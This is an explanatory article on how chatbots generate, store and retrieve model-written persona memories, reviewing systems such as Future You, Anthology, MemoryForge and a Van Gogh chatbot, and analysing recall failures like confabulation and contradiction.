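# Synthetic memories in chatbots: how language models write and retrieve them, and how recall fails

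## What synthetic memories are and how a chatbot uses them

A synthetic memory is a text that a language model writes and software stores as an experience of the chatbot's *persona*, the character or person it speaks as. When a user asks about the past, the software finds the relevant texts and adds them to the model's input. The model then answers as if remembering. Developers use synthetic memories to build companions, game characters, simulations of real people, and assistants that keep track of their users.

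### Why the memory sits outside the model

A language model takes in a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes this as p_θ(y | x), where x is the input, y is a continuation and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The expression doesn't include earlier calls to the model, and answering a question doesn't change θ, so the model itself retains nothing from one call to the next.

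A chat feels continuous because the software around the model resends the whole conversation with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, instructs them to do this, and OpenAI describes requests to its models as "independent and stateless". Both companies can now keep a conversation on their servers so that developers don't have to resend it. The model still works from the earlier text, and OpenAI bills every earlier message in a chain of replies as input again.

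According to Anthropic, a developer can write Claude's earlier turns in a conversation. The model has no private record to compare them with, so a childhood invented by another model has the same status in an API call as a genuine transcript.

*Exploring Augmentation and Cognitive Strategies for AI based Synthetic Personae* (Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola, 2024) illustrates the gap with a guessing game. A human player picks an object, remembers it and answers questions about it. A model may say it has picked an object, but unless the object's name appears somewhere in the text, the next call has no record of the choice, and the answers may not all fit one object.

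Sending everything each time works only if it fits in the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account in one call. Developers measure it in tokens, pieces of about four characters, and Anthropic's *Context windows* puts the maximum for the company's newest models at one million. A detailed past can exceed that. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 fictional characters 1,000 model-written memories each, and one character's memories come to about 1.4 million tokens. Quality also suffers well before the limit. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the input grows, and *Agent Memory* (2026) describes how models routinely miss facts in the middle of a long input. Developers therefore keep the memories in a database outside the model, the *memory store*, and send only a few with each question.

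### One question, from query to answer

For example, a developer might create a chatbot character called Bettina Kroll, a fictional piano tuner. Before any user talks to her, the developer has a language model write several hundred memories in the first person. In one, she lives over her father's bakery in Harwich and learns to sleep through the noise of the ovens starting at three in the morning. In another, she tunes her first concert grand.

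The software passes each memory to a second kind of model, which turns it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. A small distance between two embeddings indicates that their texts are related. Two of OpenAI's embedding models return lists of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. The software saves each memory in the store with its embedding.

Now a user types "Where did you grow up?" The software computes an embedding for the question and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows:

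cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

In the formula, q is the question and m is a memory. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows that the lists represent. If embeddings had only two numbers, the question might be (0.6, 0.8), the bakery (0.8, 0.6) and the concert grand (1, 0). All three arrows have length 1, so the bakery scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the concert grand scores 0.6. The software picks the bakery memory, even though it doesn't contain the words "grow up". Many systems also include other factors in the score, such as how close two memories are in time.

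Next the software assembles the prompt. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola's Vincent van Gogh chatbot retrieves memories above a minimum similarity, up to a maximum number. It combines these with a character description, task instructions and as much of the chat history as fits, then sends the result to the model with the user's question. In Bettina's case, the model might reply that she grew up over her father's bakery in Harwich and still wakes at three most mornings. The next call can include this exchange only if the software saves it.

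Engineers call this search-then-answer pattern *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Its simplest form fails when the user's words mean little out of context. In Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Personas* (2023), an interview about the company's toolkit for building on language models, the engineer Brian Krabach gives the example of a user who replies "sure". An embedding of that word matches nothing useful, so his team had a model use the recent conversation to restate what the user wanted, then searched with the restatement.

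*We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MindMem, a more elaborate answer to the same difficulty, designed for long-running character chat. MindMem starts with an ordinary embedding search. A small model then reads the results with a running summary of the character, the user and their relationship, and selects what matters now. If a user writes "I feel low today", the words have little in common with last week's talk of a job interview. But the summary lists the interview as an open worry and links to the conversations behind it, so the software can fetch those too. In the tests, the model that wrote the reply received up to 16 such records.

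### Evidence that retrieval changes answers

Dialogue models used retrieval before the current generation of chatbots. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) connected dialogue models to a copy of Wikipedia and had researchers in their laboratory rate the replies. Retrieval reduced the share of replies containing something false or jumbled from 68.2% to between 7.9% and 21.5%, depending on the design. Without retrieval, one model gave the French footballer Thierry Henry's birth year as 1931 and placed him in England's youth teams, but with retrieval it correctly described him as French and born in 1977. Raising the number of retrieved documents from 5 to 25, however, increased the best design's error rate from 7.9% to 19.8%.

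Those models are long obsolete, and their store held encyclopaedia articles about checkable things, so the result does not carry over directly to a store of invented memories. Peng and colleagues tested a closer case. They asked 16 recent models to choose which of four things a fictional character would do in a given situation. When told only the character's identifier and occupation, the models scored between 24.5% and 29.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With 30 retrieved memories in the prompt, they scored between 33.0% and 64.9%. On a subset of the questions, human readers with the same information scored 80.8% and the best model scored 64.0%.

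The researchers also swapped in another character's memories of the same kind of situation, and accuracy fell below chance. The wrong options in this test were other characters' answers, so a model that relies on the wrong character's memories will tend to pick a wrong character's answer. Retrieved memories can shape what a model does even when they belong to another character.

### Two meanings of the term

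Developers have used "synthetic memory" for two different things. The first is a past that the model invents. On MIT Media Lab's website *Future You*, young people chat with a simulation of themselves at 60. A model writes a backstory for each user from a questionnaire, and the project page calls this backstory a "synthetic memory". The project's research paper, *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), calls it a "future memory", and MIT News' *AI simulation gives people a glimpse of their potential future self* uses "future self memories".

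The second meaning comes from the Microsoft interview. Krabach's team wanted chats to run longer than the context window allowed, which in 2023 was small enough for a bot to lose track of the conversation after a few dozen exchanges. They had a model write short-term and long-term notes on the recent chat and called these notes synthetic memories. The software could then search the notes along with the original messages. Assistants that remember their users work similarly. *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (2025), a survey of the field, describes systems that retrieve a user's preferences and relationships from past conversations to fill gaps in the current one.

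Anyone with the chat log can check a note on a chat against it, but the memory of Bettina's bakery has no source except the model's output. Both kinds belong to the same subject because in each, a model writes text that is used as a memory in a later call, and the wording alone doesn't show how the text was produced.

### Three ways to judge an answer

Whether a chatbot "remembers correctly" can mean several things, and the answers may diverge.

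- *Accuracy* is agreement between an answer and what happened in a real life.
- *Faithfulness* is agreement between an answer and the memories retrieved for it, whether or not those memories are true.
- *Consistency* is agreement between a chatbot's answers at different times.

An answer can be faithful to its source and still be inaccurate. One of the retrieval systems that Shuster and colleagues tested described Henry as the current manager of the football club Monaco. This was true when they copied Wikipedia but no longer true when they wrote their paper. The system reproduced outdated information from its store, so using its sources better would not have prevented the error.

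A chatbot can also give an accurate answer that none of its retrieved memories supports. Suppose a Van Gogh chatbot retrieves only memories of Arles, and a user asks where he was born. The model can still answer "Zundert" from its training data. This does little harm with a famous painter, but if the chatbot portrays a private person who doesn't appear in the training data, a model that answers beyond its retrieved memories is guessing.

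Faithful answers can still contradict each other. Suppose the model that wrote Bettina's past also produced a memory in which she spends her whole childhood at her grandmother's house in Norwich. One wording of the question brings up Harwich and another brings up Norwich. Each answer matches the memory behind it, but a user who asks twice will notice the contradiction. Consistent answers aren't necessarily faithful either, since a chatbot can give the same made-up town every time.

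Bettina's statements about her own past cannot be checked for accuracy. She had no childhood, so no fact could make "Harwich" a wrong answer about it. A tester can only check whether her answers are consistent with her memories and her earlier answers. Her statements about the outside world can be wrong, however. Harwich is a real town, and she can be mistaken about where it is.

Future You falls in between, because only some of what it says can be checked. MIT Media Lab tells users that the system cannot predict specific details of their future lives, and its stories about life at 60 can't be checked yet. But the questionnaire also asks about the people who matter most to the user and the high and low points of the user's life so far, and the simulated older self makes a factual error if it gets those wrong.

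### Confabulation, misattribution and hallucination

*Confabulation* is a failure of recall in which a chatbot presents as remembered a detail that no record supports. Bettina's remark that she still wakes at three is a small example, because nothing in her store mentions it and the bakery memory, in which she learns to sleep through the noise, suggests the opposite. *Misattribution* is a failure in which the chatbot recalls real content but assigns it to the wrong person, time, conversation or source. An example would be Bettina claiming Leeds as her own home town after a user mentions a childhood there.

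A search of the records can distinguish the two, because it will find Leeds under the user's name but nothing about waking at three. The search depends on *source labels*, data stored with each memory that show who or what it came from, when, and whether someone recorded it or a model invented it. MindMem has something similar. Jia and colleagues link its summaries to the conversations behind them and give the system instructions that distinguish the real user from any fictional avatar.

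A detail that a chatbot states without grounds is a confabulation even if it happens to be true, as it might be in a simulation of a real person. Krabach's account in the Microsoft interview may help explain why such details arise so easily. He compares retrieved fragments of a chat to search results from a stranger's email, which show only a few lines around each match. He says models are good at filling in the blanks but do not always do so correctly.

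*Hallucination* is a broader term, and it is used loosely. It usually covers any fluent statement that is false or unsupported, including errors unrelated to remembering, such as a wrong boiling point for ethanol. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

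Researchers also use the narrower terms differently. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola avoid "confabulation" because it comes from medicine, and suggest "misattributions or false memories" for all language model errors, which makes "misattribution" much broader than the sense above. In an October 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues keep "confabulation" but restrict it to confident errors that persist when they reword the question, vary the instructions and adjust the settings that control how the model picks its words, all without adding information. If any of these changes produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a well-known trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People say two, although they know it was Noah.

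That test works only when the question has a right answer. If a user asks Bettina for the name of her first teacher and no memory covers it, there is no right answer, so rewording the question can't show what kind of error her reply is. The name is still a confabulation under the missing-record definition if it appears nowhere in her memories or earlier answers.

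## Inventing a life from a questionnaire or short profile

The more of Bettina's life the developer prepares in advance, the fewer questions the model has to answer by guessing. Writing hundreds of memories by hand is slow, so developers give a model a few facts about a person and have it invent the rest. The methods differ in how long the invented life story is and whether the chatbot receives all of it or only a selection. They also differ in how much of the story so far the prompt includes when the model writes the next piece, which affects whether the pieces fit together.

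### Future You: survey answers in a template

Future You begins with a web questionnaire. One part asks about turning points, low points and proud moments in the user's life so far, with questions the designers took from a standard psychology interview. The other part asks what career, finances, family and daily life the user would like to have at 60.

The software inserts the answers into a template that reads like the introduction to an interview. The template sets the outcome of the life in advance by describing a 60-year-old who is "successful" in the hoped-for career and has devoted their life to the project named in the survey. For each topic, the software adds probing questions to the user's statement and sends both to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. It runs these calls in parallel to shorten the wait, then joins the resulting memories into one backstory.

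Pataranutaporn and colleagues give the example of a user who would like to be a full-time high school biology teacher in Boston and is excited to help children learn about the natural world. GPT-3.5 writes a memory for this person as a retired teacher. The model keeps the job, the subject and the interest in nature, but leaves out Boston. It invents a struggling student who improves their grades and passes the class, the pride on the student's face, and a field trip to a local nature preserve.

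Once the software joins the fragments, the user's facts and the model's inventions look alike. The paper describes no source labels that would distinguish them.

Parallel writing has another cost. If a stands for the survey answers and m₁ to m_K for the memories, the method amounts to

p(m₁, …, m_K | a) = p(m₁ | a) × … × p(m_K | a)

Each memory depends on the survey but not on the other memories. The career memory could describe the user teaching in Boston for thirty years while the family memory describes them raising children in Lisbon, and no step in the process would detect the contradiction.

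A later version kept this design but used Anthropic's Claude 4 to write the memories. Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) describe this version in a second paper called *Future You*. They compared four models on eleven measures, including trust, realism and motivation, and Claude 4 did best. None of the measures tested whether the memories agreed with each other. Such consistency may matter little in a single chat of about ten minutes, and in both trials the chats strengthened users' sense of connection to their future selves. But a companion that someone talks to for months has far more opportunities to contradict itself.

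### Anthology: backstories for simulated survey respondents

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) presents Anthology, a method for creating simulated people meant to answer opinion surveys as real groups do. The researchers gave a model no starting profile and asked it how old it was, where it grew up, what events had shaped it and what it enjoyed. One of the roughly 10,000 resulting backstories describes a 23-year-old who was born in the Dominican Republic, moved to Queens at seven and plays guitar.

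The researchers used a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained further to act as an assistant. They found that assistant models gave short, evasive answers and all sounded equally helpful. That finding is now dated, since by 2026 Peng and colleagues could use an assistant model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write all 11,000 memories for their fictional characters.

A backstory written this way describes no particular person, so the researchers next had to estimate the narrator's demographics. GPT-4o searched each backstory for a stated age, income or education. When one of these was missing, another model read the backstory and answered a question about it 40 times. If 30 of the 40 answers put the narrator between 30 and 49, the backstory got a probability of 0.75 for that age group. For race, gender and party, the researchers always used this second method.

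The software then matched backstories to real survey respondents. The weight of a match is the product of the probabilities for the respondent's actual traits:

w(h, v) = P(trait 1 matches) × P(trait 2 matches) × … × P(trait k matches)

Here h is the human respondent and v is the backstory. For a woman of 40, a backstory with 0.75 for her age group and 0.9 for "female" has a weight of 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 before the other traits are included. The simplest version, greedy matching, gives each respondent the backstory with the highest weight, even if several respondents share one.

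To run the survey, the researchers put the whole backstory at the start of the prompt, added the respondent's demographic details, and asked the questions one after another. They didn't use search, so the model received the same life story whether the question was about organic food or political parties.

Moon and colleagues tested this on three surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, using six to eight questions from each. They compared simulated and real answers by Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set into the other. A distance of zero means the distributions are identical. Their main baseline was a plain biography that states the demographic facts in a few sentences.

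| Distance from real answers | Food and medicine | Politics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain biography, Llama 3 70B | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Natural backstory, Llama 3 70B | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Backstory written from demographics, Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 |
| Plain biography, Mixtral 8x22B | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Natural backstory, Mixtral 8x22B | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Backstory written from demographics, Mixtral 8x22B | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
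| Two random halves of the real respondents | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

The table's figures for natural backstories use greedy matching. With Llama, Anthology came closer to the real answers than the plain biography did on all three surveys. With Mixtral, the biography came closer on two of them, although Moon and colleagues write that Anthology consistently outperformed the other methods. For every method, the gap from the real answers was also several times the gap between one half of the respondents and the other.

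The backstories written from demographics come closest to inventing a life from a profile. A model received a real respondent's age, income, education, race and gender, and wrote a life to fit. The researchers used an assistant model here because base models sometimes strayed from the given facts. The invented lives beat the plain biography in three of the six comparisons and lost in the other three. On this evidence, expanding a profile into a life story doesn't reliably improve the answers.

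The surveys also measure whether opinions are distributed among a few thousand simulated people as they are among a few thousand real people, which is quite far from testing memory. A simulated person could give a plausible opinion on food colouring even if their backstory contradicted itself.

### MemoryForge: from one line to a memory store

Tang and Guo (2026), in *MemoryForge*, object to putting a fixed text in every prompt. They argue that a person recalls different things at a job interview and at a family dinner, while a chatbot with a fixed backstory gets the same text in both settings. They also think trait labels give too little information. Someone who is cautious because a friend defrauded them will behave differently from someone who grew up in a cautious household. MemoryForge therefore produces a store of memories, and the software retrieves the ones that suit the situation.

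Their worked example starts from the profile "a 35-year-old scientist in New York". An equation summarises the process:

p(M | π) = p_ctx(c | π) × p_org(P | c, π) × ∏ᵢ p_sim(ℓᵢ, Gᵢ, Eᵢ | P≤ᵢ, c, π, sᵢ)

The left side is the probability of ending up with a particular memory store M, given the profile π. On the right are three stages:

- p_ctx is the *context generator*, which turns the profile into a context c: personal details, the surrounding society year by year, and a cast of other people.
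- p_org is the *life organizer*, which uses the context and the profile to divide the life into a series of periods, P.
- p_sim is the *simulator*, which writes the memories of one period at a time. The symbol ∏ᵢ means that its terms are multiplied together, one for each period i.

For each period, the simulator writes a summary ℓᵢ, a set of recurring events Gᵢ and a set of specific experiences Eᵢ. It uses the plan up to that period (P≤ᵢ), the context, the profile and sᵢ, which contains all memories written so far and a running description of the character's state. The equation shows which earlier results each stage uses, but the system never calculates the probabilities in it.

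The term sᵢ marks the main difference from Future You, where no memory depends on any other. But c also appears in every later factor, so a mistake in the context will affect the whole life.

**Context.** A model first adds details missing from the profile, without changing the ones already there. The profile gives only the scientist's age, occupation and city. From these, MemoryForge creates Elena R., a woman born in 1991 who does biotech research and moved into industry after an American academic career.

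A program with fixed rules then lays out Elena's life year by year, with her age, school grade or job role and the main transitions. A model adds descriptive details such as institutions and employers but is not allowed to change the fixed entries. Another prompt creates five to ten people who were already teenagers or adults when she was born, such as parents, grandparents and family friends. Classmates and colleagues are added when the story reaches them, for a total of 16 supporting characters.

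**Milestones and periods.** The life organizer identifies events that the profile requires. Elena is a research scientist, so her life includes the defence of a doctoral dissertation. The organizer plans the periods backwards from the present, which guarantees that the life ends with the right job and age. Elena gets eight periods, including childhood and early schooling (1991–2002), doctoral research (2013–2018) and work as an industry research lead (2023–2026). A judging step checks that the dates connect and that the schooling and career are plausible, and the system revises the plan if it fails either check.

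**Three levels of memory.** The simulator works forwards through the periods. Before writing anything, it decides how many memories each one gets, with more for periods that contain more milestones or pressure. It writes no events from before age three, because adults rarely remember any, and it concentrates detailed scenes in the last five years. Tang and Guo borrow the three levels from psychological research on how people organise memories of their own lives:

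| Level | Number for Elena | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Life period | 8 | Her doctoral years were a gruelling marathon of experiments that ended with a successful defence |
| General event | 18 | At monthly networking events she balances a drink and looks for collaborators |
| Specific experience | 3 | On 15 June 2022 a journal accepts her paper after twenty months of work |

The first two levels need little more than a prompt each. To create a specific experience, MemoryForge simulates a scene using three agents, which are language models with separate instructions. The *screenwriter* chooses who is present, updates Elena's state to the date of the scene, and plans the setting and five to eight story beats. The *modulator* describes what happens at each turn and decides when the scene is over. The *protagonist* responds as Elena, giving her speech or action along with a private thought.

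In the scene about the paper, the modulator makes a notification from the journal appear on the protagonist's screen, and she hesitates with a finger over the trackpad. The modulator reveals that the journal has accepted the paper, then sends in a colleague with a question about sequencing results and a manager who smiles briefly and asks for disclosure forms. The protagonist promises the forms by noon and thinks, "So much for a moment of clarity." The system stores the whole exchange, along with a short first-person memory of relief followed by paperwork.

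While a scene runs, the software also retrieves relevant memories from earlier in the life. Elena's 29 memories took about eight minutes to produce.

### How MemoryForge scored

Tang and Guo ran two public benchmarks, each with two small commercial models, GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview, playing the characters. One of them, PersonaGym, has 200 short personas and 50 questions for each. Two other models grade the answers from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: whether the action suits the persona, how well the persona justifies it, speech habits, consistency with the persona, and avoiding toxic language.

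SimulatorArena tests whether a model can pass for a human asking an assistant for help. Tang and Guo used 35 personas and 34 tasks. Its Turing score is the distance between 50% and a judge model's accuracy in telling simulated users from real ones, so zero means the judge did no better than guessing.

They compared MemoryForge with the plain persona card and with four ways of enriching it. In the first, which they call Anthology, a model freely expands the card into a backstory, whereas the natural backstories of Moon and colleagues started without a card. SimsChat turns the card into a structured profile of career, traits and skills. DeepPersona adds attributes and life stories from a large catalogue, and Big5Chat builds a narrative around five personality traits.

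| Method | PersonaGym overall (GPT / Gemini) | Toxicity control (GPT / Gemini) | Turing score, lower is better (GPT / Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryForge | 4.61 / 4.71 | 4.52 / 4.02 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Anthology-style backstory | 4.35 / 4.62 | 4.92 / 4.45 | 22.55 / 4.90 |
| SimsChat | 4.21 / 4.26 | 4.80 / 3.77 | 20.59 / 20.59 |
| Big5Chat | 4.17 / 4.58 | 4.97 / 4.71 | 22.55 / 8.82 |
| Plain card | 4.14 / 4.54 | 4.97 / 4.08 | 4.90 / 10.78 |
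| DeepPersona | 3.98 / 3.89 | 4.58 / 3.86 | 10.78 / 24.51 |

MemoryForge ranked first overall on PersonaGym with both models. With GPT, though, almost all of its lead over the Anthology-style backstory came from speech habits, where it scored 4.26 against 3.03; the differences on the other four dimensions nearly cancelled out. Speaking more like the character, such as a Texan truck driver, improves a role-playing chatbot, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot makes better use of its invented past.

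MemoryForge's toxicity-control score was the lowest of the six with GPT and fourth with Gemini. In one question, someone at a festival mocks the truck driver's favourite country singer. With MemoryForge, the driver looks the critic "dead in the eye" and tells him to keep walking if he can't be decent. With the plain card, he says that different folks like different things. Tang and Guo see a trade-off between human-like behaviour and caution, and note that the replies contain no slurs or threats. In their other experiments, removing parts of the memory store tended to raise the toxicity-control score, which fits that reading.

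#### The plain card

On SimulatorArena, the plain card reproduced 88–89% of the writing habits specified for the personas, compared with 67–78% for the four enriched versions and 90–91% for MemoryForge. With GPT, the card also had the best Turing score of the five baselines, but with Gemini, the Anthology-style backstory and Big5Chat both scored higher.

Tang and Guo suggest that the benchmark's expert-written persona cards were already detailed, so rewriting them added redundant instructions or made-up details that conflicted with the original. This explanation is plausible and fits the mixed results for backstories written from demographics, but they offer it as an assumption and don't count such conflicts. Invention seems to help more when the original persona has little detail. On PersonaGym, where personas are about a sentence long, the plain card ranked near the bottom with GPT.

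#### What the scores can support

The difference between MemoryForge and the plain card on the Turing score may be chance. All the published scores are odd multiples of 1/102, the pattern that 51 judgements per method would produce. If there were 51, the judge was right about MemoryForge in 25 or 26 of them, and about the plain card with GPT in 23 or 28. Random guessing would often give results that far from half. The scores above 20 are too large to explain this way.

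One of the examples also weakens the interpretation. A real user asked for a party invitation and named the café, town and time. MemoryForge's simulated user left out all three, while the plain card's user included them. Tang and Guo still credit MemoryForge with matching how much real users reveal in a first message, and criticise the plain card for revealing too much.

Both tests used language models instead of human raters, so the scores reflect how human those models rated the answers to be. The raters may have the same biases as the models they grade. PersonaGym's consistency dimension compares answers with the short persona, so a chatbot could give Elena two different childhoods without lowering its score, as long as both suit a scientist in New York.

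#### Removing one part at a time

In a smaller experiment with 50 personas and 2,500 questions, Tang and Guo removed one part of the system at a time. Removing the specific experiences caused the largest drops in choosing suitable actions, justifying them and speaking in character, even though Elena's store contains only three of them. Removing the summaries of life periods caused the largest drop in consistency with the persona, and removing the general events had a moderate effect on most dimensions. Removing the social background mainly hurt speech habits, while removing the milestones hurt both speech habits and consistency.

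Tang and Guo also swapped the two models between writing the memories and playing the character. By their calculation, the choice of model for playing the character accounted for 87.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice for writing the memories accounted for 12.3%. They conclude that the design works whichever model writes the memories. But with only two models, the calculation is based on four averages, and the result could equally mean that PersonaGym isn't sensitive to differences between invented lives.

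### A fixed backstory or retrieved memories?

MemoryForge outperforms the fixed-text baselines, but it differs from them in both content and delivery, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from retrieval. Comparing retrieval of a few memories with a prompt that contains all of them would separate the two effects. Tang and Guo report no such test, although 29 memories, most of them a few sentences long, would easily fit in a modern context window.

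Peng and colleagues provide better evidence, because they varied what the model received while keeping the characters and questions the same. Their best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 64.9% with only retrieved memories, 73.0% with only a fixed profile of the character's personality, values and typical behaviour, and 77.7% with both.

The profile had an advantage in this test because experts had used it to decide which answers were correct. Still, a short description helped more than 30 detailed memories, and adding the memories to it raised the score by almost five points. A developer who has a good profile should therefore always keep it in the prompt and supplement it with retrieval.

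Another of their experiments tested how much it helps to choose memories that suit the question. On 176 questions, 16 models averaged 42.6% accuracy with memories retrieved for the situation and 36.7% with memories picked at random from the same character's life. Even the random memories beat guessing by almost twelve points, perhaps because nearly any episode reveals something about a character's personality.

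For lives as long as these characters', retrieval is a necessity anyway, because the memories don't all fit in the context window.

### Do the invented lives contradict themselves?

Moon and colleagues include a backstory in which the narrator's biological mother moves in when the narrator is 16. A few sentences later, the narrator says, "I never had a mother." The remark could be a complaint about her parenting, but a chatbot with this text in its prompt could justify two different answers about its family.

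In *Synthia*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) counted contradictions by having Gemini 2.5 Flash list pairs of conflicting passages in three collections. These were Anthology's backstories, short personas written by people, and Synthia's own backstories, each of which a model writes from a real person's social media posts.

| Collection | Share with a contradiction | Contradictions per text | Average length in words |
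|---|---|---|---|
| Anthology | 63% | 0.96 | 377 |
| Synthia | 18% | 0.22 | 311 |
| Written by people | 4% | 0.05 | 33 |

(The paper's running text gives the first two shares as 0.63% and 0.18%, but the averages per text show that these are fractions.)

The gap between the human personas and the rest is less impressive than it looks, because the human texts are only about a tenth as long. Anthology averages roughly 0.25 contradictions per hundred words, Synthia 0.07 and the human texts 0.14. The judge is also unreliable. It agreed with human annotators 69% of the time, and the paper's examples are debatable. In one, the narrator says that *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* came out around the same time, which is factually wrong but contradicts nothing else in the quoted passage. In another, someone from a wealthy family wants to help their parents with living expenses, which could happen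 if the family lost its money.

The comparison between Anthology and Synthia is more reliable, since the texts are of similar length and the same judge read both. Real posts probably gave the model something to stay consistent with. But Synthia also set the model to pick likely words almost every time, while Anthology allowed much more randomness to get varied people, so the posts may not explain the whole difference.

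#### Catching contradictions during writing

Some of the same researchers tried to prevent contradictions while the backstories were being generated. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, replaced Anthology's single prompt with a long interview. The prompt for each question includes all the model's earlier answers, and a second model checks each new answer. If a narrator who grew up in California claims to have always lived in another state, the software discards the answer and asks again. The team produced 40,000 backstories this way, averaging 2,500 tokens, and found that both length and consistency helped the simulated people match real survey answers. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) uses the same method to create its simulated participants.

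When a persona consists of separate fields, simple rules can do some of the checking. *HACHIMI* (2026), a system for inventing school students, checks for conflicts such as top marks in a subject and severe long-term difficulty with it. Such rules take little compute and are predictable, but they find only the conflicts that someone anticipated.

Neither approach covers a store of separate memories. Peng and colleagues did inspect all 11,000 of theirs. The first automatic check passed 8,991, automatic rewriting fixed another 1,935, and experts reviewed the last 74. The check looked for six defects:

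- a narrator who knows things that only come out later
- a child who judges events like an adult
- details in the wrong data field
- near-duplicates
- excessive length
- psychological jargon in minor episodes

Contradictions between memories are not on the list. Bettina's childhood in Harwich and her childhood in Norwich could both pass.

Peng and colleagues generated the memories in a way that makes such conflicts likely enough to be worth checking for. Claude wrote them in batches of 45 to 50, each covering two to five years of life. The prompt contained the character's profile, the age range and instructions on style, but the description of it doesn't mention memories from earlier batches. The profile keeps the personality stable but doesn't record details invented along the way, such as the name of a sister who appeared in batch three. A full check would be laborious, since 1,000 memories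 make 499,500 pairs.

MemoryForge has more protection against contradictions because it plans the life year by year, keeps a running record of the character's state and retrieves earlier memories. However, its judging step examines only the plan. Tang and Guo don't report how many contradictions remain in the finished memories, and they leave consistency checking to future work. Elena's 29 memories make only 406 pairs, so a person could check them by hand.

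#### The same details in different lives

Invented lives can also be too similar. *Synonymix* (2026) reports that generated life stories had different facts but very similar structure and style, and that "fluorescent lamp" and "kitchen floor" turned up in several of them. Asking the model for less probable outputs did not remove these stock details.

Elena's published memories show the same repetition within a single life. Of the four general events that Tang and Guo print, three call an activity a "ritual", and two mention a hum, one from a centrifuge and one from conversation at a party. Peng and colleagues' check for duplicates wouldn't catch this, because it only flags memories from the same stage of life whose overall wording is very similar. The repetition affects retrieval as well as style, because memories that share phrasing are harder for an embedding search to tell apart.

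## Turning documents about a life into first-person memories

Letters, diaries and biographies give a model far more material than a short profile does. People can also check a memory against the document it came from, which nobody can do for Bettina's bakery. But documents rarely read like memories. A biographer writes about "him" and may fit several events onto one page, while a letter writer leaves out what the recipient already knows. Developers therefore have a model rewrite the documents in the first person before storing them, and the model can add things that aren't in any of the documents.

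The Van Gogh chatbot built at Simon Fraser University in Canada is well documented. Its makers presented a first version in their 2024 workshop paper. The master's thesis *Exploring Data Augmentation and Memory Strategies for AI-based Synthetic Personae* (Arias Gonzalez, 2024) includes the prompts and sample outputs. *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola, 2025) describes the finished system.

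### Why the raw documents caused trouble

Arias Gonzalez first tried ordinary RAG, which retrieves passages directly from the biography and letters. When asked whether Van Gogh had lived with Gauguin, GPT-3.5 began its answer in the first person but then described how "he" cut off part of his own ear and how "Gauguin and Van Gogh" parted ways. Instructions to stay in the first person didn't reliably prevent such slips, presumably because the retrieved passages were in the third person.

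The letters are in the first person but have other drawbacks. In one, Van Gogh tells his parents about his journey from home to England. He names siblings, a former school and the places he passes, but scatters these details among long descriptions of clouds, meadows and sunsets. A passage like this is hard to match with a user's question and takes up much of the prompt when the software retrieves it.

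### From biography to screenplay

The main source is *Van Gogh: The Life*, a 976-page biography by Steven Naifeh and Gregory White Smith. A program cuts it into about 912 pieces of roughly 3,000 characters, or three paragraphs. Arias Gonzalez chose this length because shorter pieces might lack context and longer ones might bury a specific experience. The 863 letters are short enough to process whole.

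A language model in the role of a screenwriter then turns each piece into a film scene with three parts:

- a narrator's sentence explaining what was happening in Van Gogh's life
- a description of the time and place
- a voiceover of about a paragraph, in which Van Gogh tells the story himself

This produced 1,774 scenes, 913 from the biography and 861 from the letters. The voiceovers serve as the chatbot's memories.

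The screenwriter's instructions tell the model to follow the given text as closely as possible, but they also describe Van Gogh as reading from a "fictional" diary, call for him to express thoughts and emotions, and include the words "this is just a story". Some invention was intentional, since Arias Gonzalez writes that hypothetical narrative elements could enrich the memories and help the chatbot reason about plausible situations. But when the chatbot answers a user, the same texts appear in its prompt as "diary entries", with no mention that the diary is fictional.

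The collection also includes letters written *to* Van Gogh. In a letter from his brother Theo, "I" means Theo and "you" means Vincent, so the model has to rewrite it from Vincent's perspective and guess how he felt when he read it. The model handles each piece separately, so nothing except the source documents keeps two scenes about the same quarrel consistent.

### What the voiceover adds

Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola give a short example of the rewriting. The original passage says that Vincent experienced isolation in Arles in the summer of 1888 and that Theo urged him to moderate his painting pace. The voiceover has two sentences, which can be sorted piece by piece:

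| Voiceover | Original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "My brother Theo" | Theo | Supported |
| "pleads" | urged | Reworded, with more desperation |
| "for slower strokes" | a more moderate pace | Reworded and narrower, since he could also slow down by painting on fewer days |
| "But how can I deny" | Nothing about Vincent's response | Invented |
| "the fervor that fuels my existence" | Nothing about his motives | Invented |

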